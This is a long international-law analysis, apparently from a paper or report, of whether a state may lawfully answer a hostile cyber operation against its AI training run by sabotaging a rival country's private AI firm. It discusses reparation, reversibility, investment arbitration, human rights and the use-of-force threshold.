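State B's service corrupted the training run and left. State A is still a month behind, but the delay is a lasting effect and not a continuing act, so State B has nothing to stop. If the service were still altering data through a hidden back door, State A could demand that State B close it.

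State A hasn't lost its right to respond, because State B still owes reparation. The International Law Commission reasoned that otherwise a state could make itself immune from countermeasures by ending its wrongful act, however serious the act and even if it refused to pay for the damage. Schmitt writes that a state may not take countermeasures over a wrongful act that is complete and unlikely to recur, but that they may continue while reparation is due.

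Finland, whose position Dias discusses, has observed that countermeasures should normally be taken while the wrongful act is going on, but that the victim of a cyber operation may be able to identify its attacker only afterwards. An AI developer may take weeks to discover that someone has tampered with a training run. On the Commission's approach, State A still has a claim after such a delay, but it would demand reparation rather than cessation.

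Reparation can take three forms. Restitution restores the situation that existed before the breach, compensation covers financial losses that restitution can't undo, and satisfaction is something like an acknowledgement or an apology. State A can't get back the 30 days it lost, so restitution is of little use here. Compensation would cover the $120 million of wasted computing. It might also cover lost profits if State A could prove them, which would be hard for a publicly funded project that has no customers yet.

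If the lost month has no provable monetary value, an apology may be all that State A can claim for it. The International Law Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that a state that had stopped its breach and offered compensation could properly face countermeasures for also refusing satisfaction, such as an apology. So if State B paid the $120 million, State A would have little left to demand, even though it would still be a month behind. Officials who care mainly about the race will find that unsatisfying, but a loss that money doesn't repair doesn't give State A standing permission to sabotage State B.

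### Reparation for the copied weights

State A may care more about its copied weights than about the failed run. But on most views of sovereignty, copying them remotely was probably not a breach, in which case State B owes no reparation for it.

There is a way around this only if the unauthorised entry was itself the breach, as the African Union would say. Reparation covers the injury that a wrongful act causes. State B's service copied the weights during the same break-in in which it corrupted the run, so State B would have to make reparation for the theft too. Under the German or Canadian approach, the breach would be the harm done to the training run. That harm didn't cause the theft, because the service could have copied the weights without touching the run.

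Suppose State B does owe reparation for the weights. Returning them would achieve nothing, because State A never lost its own copy. State A lost exclusive possession of the model, which State B can restore only by deleting every copy it holds.

East Timor made a similar demand of Australia in 2013, after Australian intelligence officers took documents and data from the Canberra office of a lawyer advising East Timor in a dispute with Australia. East Timor asked the International Court of Justice to order Australia to return the material and destroy all copies. The Court ordered Australia to keep the material sealed in the meantime and not to use it against East Timor. Australia returned the documents in 2015 and the case ended, so the Court never decided whether the seizure was unlawful or what reparation would have required.

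Deletion is harder to arrange for weights. State B could say it had deleted them but keep a copy on a disk. It may also have adapted the weights into new models or trained other models on the stolen model's answers, and deleting the original files would not remove those models. Its engineers would still know what they learned from studying the stolen model. State A could ask for inspections, but State B would be very unlikely to let State A's inspectors into its intelligence service.

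That makes compensation the more realistic remedy, although the amount is uncertain. State A can still use its model, so it can't claim the whole cost of developing it. One possible measure is the price of a licence, which domestic courts sometimes use when one company steals another's trade secrets. But that figure is largely fictional if State A wouldn't have licensed the model to State B at any price.

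It also matters whether State B breaks the law for as long as it keeps the weights. If it does, State A can demand cessation, and its position is much stronger. Keeping the weights looks like a lasting effect of the theft rather than a continuing breach, because no general rule prohibits possessing another state's information. The argument for a continuing breach is that a state that wrongfully seizes a ship goes on wronging the owner's state until it releases the ship. But holding the ship deprives the owner of it, while State B's copy deprives State A of nothing it physically had.

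If the weights were instead copied from an embassy's files, State A could plausibly argue that the breach would last until State B gave up the copy, because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects diplomatic archives "at any time and wherever they may be".

### Reversibility

Under Article 49(3), a state must as far as possible take countermeasures in a way that lets it resume performing the obligation it has suspended. The International Law Commission based this on the rule that a state suspending a treaty must do nothing in the meantime that would prevent the treaty from coming back into force.

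If the rule were only about resuming obligations, it would hardly restrict sabotage. State A wants to set aside its duty to respect State B's sovereignty, and State A could resume that duty the day after deleting every AI model in State B.

The Commission's explanation of countermeasures rules out that reading. The Commission wrote that countermeasures aim to restore lawful relations, not to create "new situations which cannot be rectified whatever the response" of the responsible state, and that inflicting irreparable damage on that state could amount to punishment. So the effects of a measure matter as well as the legal duty behind it.

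But the limit isn't absolute. The Commission accepted that some countermeasures unavoidably cause collateral damage that outlasts them. If a state suspends an aviation agreement, for example, the airlines will never fly the cancelled flights. The words "as far as possible" mean that a state with several lawful and effective options should choose one that lets it resume its obligations afterwards. In Dias's view, it needn't choose the most reversible one.

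Lawyers have debated how reversible a countermeasure must be since Western governments froze Russian state assets after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Some say that confiscating the assets, rather than freezing them, would be too final to count as a countermeasure. Dias replies that the Articles don't require complete reversibility, and that a government could in theory repay the money it had taken. She adds that a measure that is hard to reverse may put more pressure on the responsible state, but warns that irreversible measures could easily amount to punishment.

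Even if she is right about confiscation, the argument helps State A only a little. A government that has spent confiscated money can repay the same amount from its budget, but if State A destroys the only copies of a set of weights, it has nothing equivalent to give back.

### When a countermeasure has to end

Article 53 requires State A to end its countermeasures as soon as State B has complied, so State A has to be able to end them. It couldn't do so if it used a program that spreads by itself through Firm F's network and its engineers didn't know how to recall the program. State A would also have to remove any software it had left in Firm F's computers, since it would have no excuse for keeping it there once State B had complied.

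Since no court supervises this, State A must decide when State B has done enough, again at its own risk. Suppose State A demands $300 million and State B pays $120 million. If a tribunal later finds that $120 million was the full amount owed, any countermeasures State A continued after the payment were unlawful. If State B has paid only half of what it owes, State A may keep up some pressure for the rest, but probably less than before.

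### The four proposals

State A's four proposals differ in how much State B could recover by complying.

| Proposal | What State B can recover by complying | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt Firm F's training for ten days | Access to the computers and to the work saved before the interruption | The time and the cost of idle machines |
| Secretly corrupt Firm F's training data | The original data, if State A recorded its changes or Firm F has a clean copy | The computing spent on bad data |
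| Delete the weights and backups | Nothing | The models, unless Firm F trains them again |
| Damage the data centre | Nothing until someone repairs or replaces the equipment | The use of the centre in the meantime |

The interruption fits the rule best, but the fixed ten-day term that the officials have proposed makes it resemble a punishment. If State B paid on the third day, State A would have to restore access that day. If State B hadn't paid by the tenth, State A would be giving up its leverage for no reason. State A should instead tell State B what it wants and restore access once State B complies, perhaps with ten days as an upper limit.

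Even then, Firm F can't recover the lost time, though it could probably resume training where it stopped, because developers usually save their progress. Schmitt considers a similar problem with denial-of-service operations. The injured state can restore the service afterwards, but the target may no longer be able to do whatever the operation prevented. He doesn't think this makes the countermeasure unlawful.

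This seems right in general, because almost any countermeasure delays the other side, and few would be lawful if delay ruled them out. But there is a serious objection when AI companies are racing each other. An airline that loses ten days of flights can sell tickets again once flights resume. If a ten-day delay makes Firm F release its model three days after its main rival instead of a week before, it may lose customers and investors permanently, even though State A's measure was temporary.

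No court has dealt with this, but lost time is probably acceptable as a side effect and not as the aim. If State A interrupts the training because State B will want it to resume, State A can lift the pressure by letting it resume. But if State A does so because ten days are enough for its own project to catch up, it gets what it wanted whether or not State B ever pays. The timing of the interruption would be evidence of State A's aim. An interruption just before a deadline that won't come again, such as the close of bidding for a large contract, would look much more like an attempt to inflict irreparable damage.

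Secretly corrupting Firm F's data has a more basic defect. State B can't respond to pressure it doesn't know about. Its officials would see a company with a disappointing model and have no idea that paying State A would help. In the report by Chen and colleagues, the Chinese team made a related point while discussing proportionality, that the harm a state perceives, rather than the harm it actually suffers, presses it to correct its behaviour.

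State A could partly repair the defect by revealing the operation later. It might tell State B that it had altered some of Firm F's data and would identify the altered files once State B paid. State B would then have a reason to comply, but the damage before the announcement would still have served no permitted purpose. State A would also need an exact record of its changes. Models that Firm F had already trained on the altered data might have to be trained again, so the longer State A kept the operation secret, the less of the damage it could undo.

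Dias offers a possible defence of secret operations. She argues that "to induce" can include securing compliance directly, as when a victim breaks into the computers attacking it and disables them. The attacker needn't know who did it, because the operation itself stops the breach. This reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "induce", which suggests influencing someone's decision, but Dias notes that several states used words like "obtain" and "secure" in their comments on the Articles.

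Her argument wouldn't help State A justify corrupting Firm F's data. The firm took no part in the attack, and corrupting its data would neither stop a breach nor repair one. The argument would fit better if State A broke into State B's intelligence service and deleted the stolen weights. If State B has a duty to delete them, State A would be carrying out that duty for it. If copying the weights was lawful, State B has no such duty, and the deletion would need some other justification.

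Of the four, deleting Firm F's own weights most clearly fails to serve the permitted purpose. State B would get nothing back by complying, so the deletion would give it no reason to comply. If the loss did frighten State B into paying, it would be because State B feared another deletion, and State A would have destroyed the first set of models just to make that threat convincing. State A also could not claim that only deletion would be effective, because it could encrypt the weights where they are and hand over the key when State B paid, as ransomware gangs do with their victims' files. State B would then have a reason to pay, and Firm F could recover its models.

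Physical damage to the data centre is in one respect easier to undo than deletion, because Firm F can buy new equipment but may never reproduce a lost model exactly. However, State A can't lift the damage when State B complies. Replacing specialised chips and power equipment can take months, and the centre would stay out of use during that time even if State B had paid on the first day. Because the interruption is available as an effective alternative, State A couldn't say that it had chosen a reversible measure "as far as possible", whether or not the damage would also be a use of force.

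## Whether a private AI firm may be the target

All four of State A's proposals would hurt Firm F, which did nothing to State A. The International Court of Justice said in the Danube case that a countermeasure must be "directed against" the responsible state. Firm F is separate from State B, with its own shareholders, staff and bank accounts, so at first sight it is the wrong target.

Taken literally, though, this objection would rule out most countermeasures, because private people use most of what states can withhold from each other. For example, a government that suspends an aviation agreement grounds airlines and strands passengers. Lawyers therefore need a way to distinguish a measure against a state that incidentally hurts a company from a measure against the company itself.

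### The case for allowing it

A countermeasure suspends a duty owed to the responsible state, so State A's lawyers would ask which duty the sabotage of Firm F breaches and to whom State A owes it.

State B's criminal law surely forbids foreign hackers to enter Firm F's network, but that is domestic law. The main duty in question under international law is State A's duty to respect State B's sovereignty. State A owes that duty to State B, not to Firm F, which has no sovereignty. If State B's own breach entitles State A to suspend the duty, the sabotage is a measure against State B that affects it through Firm F's loss.

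In the *Rainbow Warrior* affair, France had to compensate New Zealand for sinking Greenpeace's ship in Auckland. This supports the idea that sabotaging private property wrongs the state where the property is. New Zealand's claim didn't depend on any tie to the victims, since the ship flew the British flag and the photographer who died was Dutch. By the same reasoning, wrecking a private data centre in State B would wrong State B, so it could be excused as a countermeasure against State B.

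The rest of the affair helps State A less. Greenpeace brought a separate claim, and in 1987 arbitrators ordered France to pay it $8.1 million. France had agreed to that arbitration, so the award doesn't prove that Greenpeace held rights against France under general international law. But it shows that a state may have to answer to the owner as well as to the other government, and it may not be able to use the same excuse against both.

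There is also a precedent for a countermeasure against one named company. In the air services dispute, France had stopped the US airline Pan American from flying between the west coast of the United States and Paris with a change of aircraft in London. The United States threatened to block Air France's flights from Paris to the west coast, and the tribunal upheld the threat as a lawful countermeasure. But the French state owned most of Air France, and the United States threatened to withhold permission to land, not to damage any aircraft.

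Schmitt's 2014 article and the Tallinn commentary broadly support allowing private targets. Under their approach, a countermeasure must breach a duty owed to the responsible state and press that state to comply, but the computers it affects needn't belong to the government. But both discuss cyber operations in general, and no court has yet had to decide whether a state may wreck the main product of a company that took no part in the original wrong.

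### The case against

The International Law Commission accepted that countermeasures may "incidentally affect" outsiders. It gave the example of a state suspending a trade agreement, after which some companies lose business or even go bankrupt. It called such effects indirect and thought states couldn't entirely avoid them.

Sabotage doesn't fit that description well. A government that suspends a trade agreement may never have heard of the companies that fail as a result. But if State A's engineers spend a month studying Firm F's network and then wipe its storage, they intend to harm Firm F, and the harm to State B is indirect.

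Suspending an agreement also takes away only what the injured state had been providing. An exporter loses access to a market but keeps its factory. Firm F's models never depended on any favour from State A. State A's lawyers could reply that State A is withholding its respect for State B's territory, which is formally correct. But a lawyer could describe any attack as non-performance of a duty not to attack, so this reply can't be enough on its own.

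The disagreement is over whether "directed against" refers to the duty that State A suspends or to the thing it hits. The Commission's explanation mostly concerns duties. A countermeasure excuses a breach only between the injured state and the responsible state, so an act that also breaches a duty to a third state remains wrongful towards that state. For companies and other outsiders, the Commission asked whether they have "individual rights in the matter". If they have none, they can't complain, and the Commission didn't make this depend on whether the injured state meant to affect them.

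The Commission was also aware that governments might use people as leverage. It wrote that if countermeasures could target diplomats, diplomats would become "resident hostages" for their government's wrongs. Firm F could argue that it would be a hostage too, but the Commission wrote a special rule for diplomats and none for companies. The separate protection for fundamental human rights also suggests that countermeasures can otherwise affect private people, since that protection would serve little purpose if they couldn't.

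The reading based on duties therefore fits the text better, and private ownership does not by itself protect Firm F from being targeted. As between State A and State B, it rules out none of the four proposals. The Commission's words "incidentally" and "indirect" still matter, because they describe the cases it had in mind, and sabotage is very different from those cases. The more a measure consists simply of harming Firm F, the better State A has to explain how the harm would push State B's government to comply. That is easy if Firm F supplies half the ministries in State B. But if its founder is the government's loudest critic, ministers might welcome the firm's ruin, and harming it would put no pressure on them.

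### Three rulings on a Mexican tax

The fullest discussion of companies affected by a countermeasure comes from three tribunals that ruled on Mexico's soft-drink tax. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), Mexico expected to sell its surplus sugar duty-free in the United States. The United States relied on a side letter that limited such sales to 250,000 tons a year, but Mexico denied that the letter was valid. Mexico tried to take the dispute to a NAFTA panel, but complained that the United States blocked the appointment of panellists.

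Meanwhile, American-owned factories in Mexico were making corn syrup, which was replacing cane sugar in soft drinks. In December 2001 Mexico's Congress imposed the tax at 20 per cent and exempted drinks sweetened only with cane sugar. Corn Products, one of the syrup producers, said that its customers immediately switched to sugar and that it had to close a plant. Mexico repealed the tax effective January 2007 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

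The American owners sought compensation under Chapter Eleven of NAFTA. In that chapter, each member promised to treat investors from the other members no worse than its own, and agreed that those investors could take it to arbitration. The cases went to tribunals under the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. Mexico told each tribunal that the tax was a countermeasure against the United States.

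The tribunal in ICSID's *Archer Daniels Midland Company v. The United Mexican States* (2007) thought the countermeasures defence was available in principle. Chapter Eleven neither provided for countermeasures nor prohibited them, so customary law applied. The companies objected that the treaty gave them rights of their own, which a dispute between governments couldn't affect. The majority held instead that the governments owed the duty to treat investors properly only to each other. Investors benefited from the duty but held only a procedural right to start an arbitration.

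The majority relied partly on what the American and Canadian governments had argued in other cases. Mexico still lost, because the tribunal found that its purpose was protectionist and that the tax was disproportionate.

Arthur Rovine, one of the three arbitrators, accepted the result but not the majority's account of investors' rights. In *Concurring Opinion of Arthur W. Rovine*, he wrote that a countermeasure against a state cannot remove its investors' right to redress, whether that right is procedural or substantive. He pointed out that Mexico's argument would have allowed it to expropriate the companies' factories without paying because the United States had broken its trade obligations. He added that none of the government submissions the majority cited was about countermeasures. He also found support in the Commission's commentary on Article 33, which mentions investment agreements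 when it discusses duties a state owes to someone other than a state.

Less than two months after the first award, the tribunal in ICSID's *Corn Products International, Inc. v. The United Mexican States* (2008) came to the opposite conclusion about the same tax. It held that a countermeasure may damage a company's interests but can't remove its rights. A company that loses customers when its government's trade agreement lapses has only an interest at stake. The tribunal thought Corn Products also had rights, because Mexico owed duties under Chapter Eleven to the company itself. So even if the tax was excusable towards the United States, it would still be a wrong to Corn Products.

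The tribunal found it "counterintuitive" that a company could sue in its own name and for its own benefit over rights that belonged solely to its government. The company runs the case and keeps the compensation, and it may argue points that its government opposes. The tribunal also criticised the traditional theory that a state that brings a claim for an injured citizen is asserting its own right. If that were true, it would be hard to explain why the citizen normally has to try the local courts first, or why the claim can fail if the citizen changes nationality after the injury. The tribunal considered the theory a fiction that lawyers had needed because only states could bring international claims.

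Mexico pointed to the air services award, where the United States had lawfully acted against Air France. The ICSID tribunal in *Corn Products* replied that that case was between two governments arguing over their own rights, and Air France had made no claim.

A third tribunal ruled in 2009 on a claim against Mexico by the American food company Cargill. According to *Revisiting the Availability of Countermeasures in Investment Arbitration* (2024), the tribunal received the Archer Daniels Midland award while it was deliberating, but decided that investors do hold substantive rights. It noted that the investor starts the arbitration and is the party named in the award, whereas a traditional claim belongs to the government. A right that governments create by agreement can still be held by someone else. Even if the United States had wronged Mexico, Mexico could not use that as a defence against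 Cargill.

The 2024 chapter favors the Archer Daniels Midland view. It argues that Article 50 lists the duties to individuals that countermeasures can't affect, and the duties in investment treaties are not on the list. It also points out that many of these treaties let a government protect its essential security in an international emergency, so investors sometimes suffer for disputes that aren't their fault.

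Neither argument is very strong. Article 50 protects certain duties even when the injured state owes them to the responsible state. If Mexico owed its duty to Corn Products itself, the company didn't need that protection, because Article 49 didn't excuse a breach of that duty. A security clause is an exception that the governments wrote into the treaty, with its own conditions, so it doesn't show that there is also an unwritten one.

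The chapter is more convincing when it quotes the lawyer Martins Paparinskis, who thinks the nature of investors' rights can differ from treaty to treaty. Governments can specify in a treaty whether investors hold rights directly, but few do. Still, two of the three tribunals rejected the defence on principle, and Rovine agreed with them on the main point. State A would be unwise to expect a countermeasure to defeat a claim by a protected investor.

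State A would also have trouble proving its defence. In both published decisions described above, the arbitrators held that they couldn't decide whether the United States had broken its other NAFTA duties. Mexico argued in *Corn Products* that a genuine belief in a reasonable case should be enough, but the tribunal insisted on an actual breach. It also refused to pause the case until someone else had decided the question. Similarly, State A might have to prove that State B had corrupted its training run to arbitrators who had no power to rule on State B's conduct. *Revisiting the Availability of Countermeasures in Investment Arbitration* argues that tribunals do have the power to examine every part of the defence, but the NAFTA tribunals didn't accept that.

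Mexico's defence even helped to prove discrimination, because the ICSID tribunal in *Corn Products* treated it as an admission that Mexico had targeted the syrup producers partly for their links to the United States. To show that it was putting pressure on State B, State A would likewise have to say that it chose Firm F because the firm belongs to State B's economy. An investor protected by a treaty could then quote that statement as evidence of discrimination by nationality.

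### What Firm F's shareholders could claim

Investment treaties usually protect what investors from one state own in the territory of another, and they bind the state where the investment is. Mexico was in that position because the drinks it taxed were made with syrup from factories in Mexico. State A would be attacking Firm F from abroad, and Firm F's business is mainly in State B, so in most cases State A would have no obligations to Firm F's shareholders under such a treaty.

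The shareholders from State C invested in a company in State B, so a treaty between those two states would protect them against State B's government, not against State A. Many treaties promise investors "full protection and security", so they might complain that State B had failed to protect the firm, but they would have to show that this promise covers foreign hackers. The shareholders from State A can't normally use an investment treaty against their own government. They would have to sue in State A's courts under its domestic law, where secrecy and official immunities might defeat their claims.

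Some tribunals have applied a treaty outside a state's recognised borders. After Russia took control of Crimea in 2014, Ukrainian investors there won claims against Russia under its investment treaty with Ukraine. But Russia was governing Crimea, with its own officials and courts. A state that breaks into one company's computers for a few days doesn't control the territory around them, so a tribunal probably wouldn't treat the two situations alike.

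The position changes if Firm F owns a subsidiary in State A. Suppose the subsidiary runs a data centre there and holds a copy of the weights, and the two states have an investment treaty. If State A orders its police to seize the machines, Firm F can bring a claim, and on the reasoning in *Corn Products* it makes no difference that State B struck first. State A might owe compensation for openly seizing the machines at home but not, under the same treaty, for secretly wiping the firm's computers abroad. This odd result comes from the treaties' territorial limits. State A would still need an excuse towards State B for the attack abroad, but may not need one for a seizure at home if no treaty forbids it.

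Shareholders can't easily avoid these limits by asking their governments to claim for them. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice refused to let Belgium claim for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that Spain had allegedly ruined. The alleged wrong was to the company, so the right to claim normally belonged to the company's own state. Firm F's state is State B, which committed the original wrong, so State A could raise its countermeasure as a defence if State B claimed.

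The *Corn Products* tribunal's criticism of the traditional theory could undermine even this. If a government that claims for harm to a company is enforcing the company's own right, a countermeasure against the government shouldn't affect that right. Many ordinary countermeasures, such as freezing private bank accounts, would then fail. But the tribunal didn't need to go that far to decide a NAFTA claim, and its remark is weak authority for protecting companies that have no treaty to rely on.

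### Property and other human rights

Article 50(1)(b) bars countermeasures that affect obligations to protect "fundamental human rights". Firm F might argue that this covers its property. The International Law Commission didn't list the fundamental rights, but it pointed to those that human rights treaties don't let states suspend even in a war or other emergency, such as freedom from torture. Property isn't among them, and the two main UN human rights covenants, both from 1966, don't contain a general right to property.

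Regional treaties differ over whether companies have such rights. The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", which includes companies. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to pay nearly €1.9 billion to the shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The American Convention on Human Rights also protects property, but the Inter-American Court said in 2016 that companies themselves don't hold rights under it.

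On this evidence, a company's property is probably not a fundamental human right for the purposes of Article 50. But a state may still owe a duty directly to a company, even if the duty isn't fundamental. Rovine observed that the Articles don't make fundamental human rights the only rights of outsiders that countermeasures leave intact. Mexico's own lawyers accepted in the Archer Daniels Midland hearing that human rights would be independent of the dispute between the governments. So if the European Convention protects Firm F against State A, State A can't answer the firm's claim by pointing to what State B did.

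The Convention probably doesn't protect Firm F against a remote operation, because it obliges states to secure rights only to people "within their jurisdiction". In *Banković* (2001), the European Court refused to hear claims over NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade, because the states that took part did not control the area and being able to bomb people did not bring them within the attackers' jurisdiction. Most of the Tallinn experts similarly thought that human rights duties abroad depend on physical control over a territory or a person.

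Later cases have weakened this rule slightly. In *Carter v. Russia* (2021), the Court held Russia responsible for the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London because its agents had planned the killing and had physical power over his life. A lawyer for Firm F could argue that a planned attack on one named company abroad is similar. But *Carter* was about a murder by agents at the scene, and the Court would have to extend it a long way to cover damage to data.

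In *Wieder and Guarnieri* (2023), the Court allowed privacy claims against Britain by two people who lived abroad, because British agencies had intercepted and searched their communications in Britain. That ruling may well apply if State A is a party to the European Convention and copies the emails of Firm F's staff to search them on its own territory. The ruling is harder to apply if State A corrupts files on a disk in State B, even if the hackers are in State A, because the harm happens in State B.

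The people who depend on Firm F have a better claim to the protection of Article 50 than the company does. The International Law Commission drew on a 1997 comment by the UN committee on economic and social rights, which distinguished pressure on a governing elite from suffering inflicted on the most vulnerable. Interrupting a training run shouldn't affect models already in use. Deleting the weights and backups could shut them down, and if a hospital relies on one to sort emergency patients, people might die. State A couldn't justify those deaths as a means of making State B pay compensation. It would have to find out what Firm F's models do before interfering with them, which is another reason to prefer interrupting training.

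Article 50 keeps existing human rights duties in force but doesn't create new ones. If State A owes no duties to patients in State B because it doesn't control them, a strict lawyer could argue that a countermeasure that harms them affects no human rights duty. The UN Human Rights Committee rejected this narrow view for the right to life in 2018, when it wrote that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad whom its activities affect directly and foreseeably. The Committee's comments don't bind states, and some governments dispute this one, but a government that relied on the strict argument would have to defend the claim that it may kill patients through a cyber operation as long as they are in another country.

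### Firm F's ties to its own state

Many AI companies have closer ties to a government than Firm F does. The government may fund them, own shares in them or buy their models for its armed forces. These ties alone do not make a company part of the state, because the tests for attribution are much stricter, but they can affect how convincingly State A presents the sabotage as pressure on State B.

If State B owned Firm F, most of the objection about private targets would disappear, because the state would bear the loss as owner. Public funding also weakens the objection, but by less. A government that has put billions into a company has a reason to pay $120 million to restart its training. A small research grant to a company that could manage without it gives the government little reason to pay.

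A contract with State B's defence ministry doesn't make Firm F a lawful target. The law of war allows an army to attack some factories because they make weapons, but countermeasures are a peacetime remedy and have no such category. The contract may show that State B would care about the interruption. It may also mean that the sabotage interferes with State B's defence, an inherently governmental function, and so breaches State B's sovereignty in a second way. State A also owes State B the duty not to interfere with that function, so the law of countermeasures could still excuse the breach.

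If Firm F's engineers had helped with the break-in on the intelligence service's instructions, their acts would count as State B's, and making Firm F suffer for them would seem fairer. But the purpose of a countermeasure would still be to make State B comply, not to punish the firm. The firm's participation would matter most if the attack were still going on from its computers, since disabling them would help end the breach. Similarly, if State B had given Firm F the stolen weights and had a duty to recover and delete them, deleting that copy would be much easier to defend than deleting the firm's own models.

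Suppose Firm F had attacked State A's project for its own commercial reasons, without State B's knowledge. State A would have no right to take countermeasures, because State B would have committed no breach. The law might therefore allow State A to sabotage an innocent company in response to a breach by State B, but not a company that had itself attacked State A's project. This counterintuitive result follows because hacking Firm F breaches a duty owed to State B, and a crime by a company on State B's territory doesn't release State A from that duty.

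State A could still prosecute the firm's engineers, or ban its products unless a trade or investment agreement prohibited it. It could also give State B the evidence. If State B then let the attacks continue, State A could invoke the disputed duty of due diligence.

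## The ban on force and where sabotage crosses it

Being private doesn't by itself protect Firm F from countermeasures, but the law limits how State A may harm it. Under Article 50(1)(a), countermeasures may not affect a state's duty to refrain from "the threat or use of force". If a proposed act amounts to force, State A can't justify it as a countermeasure, even if State B did more damage first.

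The duty to refrain from force comes from Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. It also covers threats, so if State A told State B to pay $120 million or lose a data centre to a missile, the message would be unlawful even if State A never fired. The International Law Commission treated political and economic coercion as separate from force, but still subject to the other limits on countermeasures, mainly proportionality. Within those limits, State A could threaten to freeze State B's bank deposits.

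### When a cyber operation is force

In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. A computer program can therefore be a means of force, depending on the result. In *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) surveyed what governments had said about the law on resorting to force (*jus ad bellum*). Every government that had addressed whether a cyber operation counts as force looked at the operation's consequences.

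The usual test for force is the operation's "scale and effects", meaning how much harm it does and what kind. The Court first used the phrase in *Nicaragua* to identify armed attacks, and the Tallinn experts borrowed it to identify force. Under Rule 69 of their manual, a cyber operation is force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that counts as force. For example, if hackers opened the gates of a dam and flooded a town, that would count as force under this rule because bombing the dam would have the same result.

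Comparing cyber operations with conventional attacks works well for physical harm. No government denies that a cyber operation is force if it seriously injures people or does extensive damage to objects, and most lawyers would include lesser damage unless it is trivial. The comparison helps less when an operation breaks nothing, because bombs nearly always cause physical damage.

For those cases, the experts listed factors that governments would probably consider, including how severe the consequences are, how quickly and directly they follow, how deeply the attacker intruded, and whether the operation was military. Only severity can be decisive by itself. Denmark, Sweden and the United States have published similar lists, but each government chooses its own factors, and careful lawyers could easily reach different answers about the same operation.

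Governments disagree most about three kinds of operation that cause no physical damage:

- **Disabling a system.** Schmitt and Pakkam cite ten governments that count a loss of function as damage, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Iran and Singapore. Their examples mostly concern critical infrastructure. Singapore refers to a sustained, long-term outage, and France excludes effects that are limited or reversible.
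- **Economic harm.** Norway thinks that digital sabotage of a country's banking system may be force if it causes widespread economic effects and destabilisation. The Netherlands and Denmark say they can't rule this out. Other governments have mostly avoided the question.
- **Destroying data.** None of the positions that Schmitt and Pakkam quote treats deletion as force in itself. It would have to qualify through its consequences, for example if a hospital lost its records and patients died.

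The American position is less clear. Ney said in 2020 that Defense Department lawyers ask whether an operation causes physical injury or damage that would count as force if a missile or mine had caused it. This test seems to require physical harm. But in 2021 the United States gave the UN a longer list of factors, including the target and the attacker's intent, and did not say that physical harm was required.

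North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures is a useful precedent because it destroyed a private company's data. The hackers also disabled computers, and they struck shortly before Sony was due to release a comedy about North Korea's leader. Barack Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism" rather than an act of war. His remark suggests that the United States did not see wiping a company's computers as force, although one president's remark doesn't settle the law and "act of war" isn't a term from the UN Charter. The United States might react differently if the victim were its leading AI company.

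### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known case of code that broke machines. The worm took over the controllers of the centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders used to enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. It changed the centrifuges' speed until many of them failed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Schmitt puts the number damaged at more than 1,000. According to press reports, the United States and Israel ran the operation, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

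Few lawyers would doubt that breaking 1,000 centrifuges with explosives would be a use of force. Schmitt and Johnson (2021), in *Responding to Hostile Cyber Operations*, think the Stuxnet cyber operation was clearly one too. The Tallinn experts were divided on whether it was also an armed attack.

Governments have said much less. Iran's president admitted in 2010 that software had caused problems with some centrifuges, but Corn and Jensen noted in a Lieber Institute post that no state had called this a use of force. In 2020 Iran's armed forces published a general position that counts cyber operations as force if they cause widespread and grave material damage. Under it, the ban protects both public and private vital infrastructure.

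This silence is only weak evidence that governments think such sabotage is lawful. Iran may have wanted to hide how badly the plant was damaged, or to avoid pressure to retaliate, and the suspected attackers had no reason to discuss it. But the silence means that the usual classification of Stuxnet relies on experts and general statements, not on how any government classified the event.

An attacker could do something similar to a data centre by switching off its cooling or overloading its power equipment. If State A wrecked Firm F's machines that way, the fact that it had only sent commands would not exempt it from the ban on force.

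### May a state answer small-scale force with force?

Suppose State B's program had burned out 200 of State A's chips instead of corrupting a training run. On most views that would be force, but not serious enough to be an armed attack, so State A would have no right of self-defence. Lawyers disagree about whether State A could then burn out some of State B's chips as a forcible countermeasure.

The disagreement goes back to *Nicaragua*, in which the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose rebels had allegedly received arms from Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks, and that supplying rebels with arms was not one of them. Such acts could justify only proportionate countermeasures by the victim, so the United States couldn't use force on El Salvador's behalf. The Court didn't say whether the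 victim's own countermeasures could involve force.

Judge Bruno Simma tried to fill this gap in *Oil Platforms*, where the Court rejected the American claim of self-defence against Iran. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma* (2003), he wrote that the victim of a smaller attack, such as the mining of a single warship, may take strictly proportionate military measures to defend itself. He reserved full-scale self-defence for armed attacks. In his view, the smaller measures had to be immediate, and the American strikes on the oil platforms didn't qualify.

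Simma spent most of his discussion of force complaining that the Court hadn't condemned the American strikes clearly enough, although lawyers who want looser rules often cite his opinion. He also called the ban on force a peremptory rule, which states can't set aside even by agreement. It would be odd if an ordinary countermeasure could excuse a breach of such a rule. His proposal makes more sense as a smaller version of self-defence, which would let a state use force to stop an attack but not to collect a debt.

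A minority of the experts behind the first Tallinn Manual (2013) also thought that a state could answer low-level force with force. Tsagourias (2015) developed their view in *The Law Applicable to Countermeasures against Low-Intensity Cyber Operations*. He points out that the International Law Commission left the use of force to other rules, so its Articles can't settle whether forcible reprisals are lawful. The Charter bans all force but mentions self-defence only against armed attacks, which leaves open how a state may answer force short of an armed attack. If the victim may respond only peacefully, an aggressor can use low-level force often and at little risk.

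Tsagourias also relies on what states do. In 1986 the United States bombed Libya after an attack in West Berlin killed an American serviceman. In 1998 it struck targets in Sudan and Afghanistan after the bombing of two American embassies. The United States called both operations self-defence, but he thinks they were closer to reprisals. In 1998, for example, it stressed that it had repeatedly asked the two governments to stop supporting the bombers, a traditional way to justify a reprisal.

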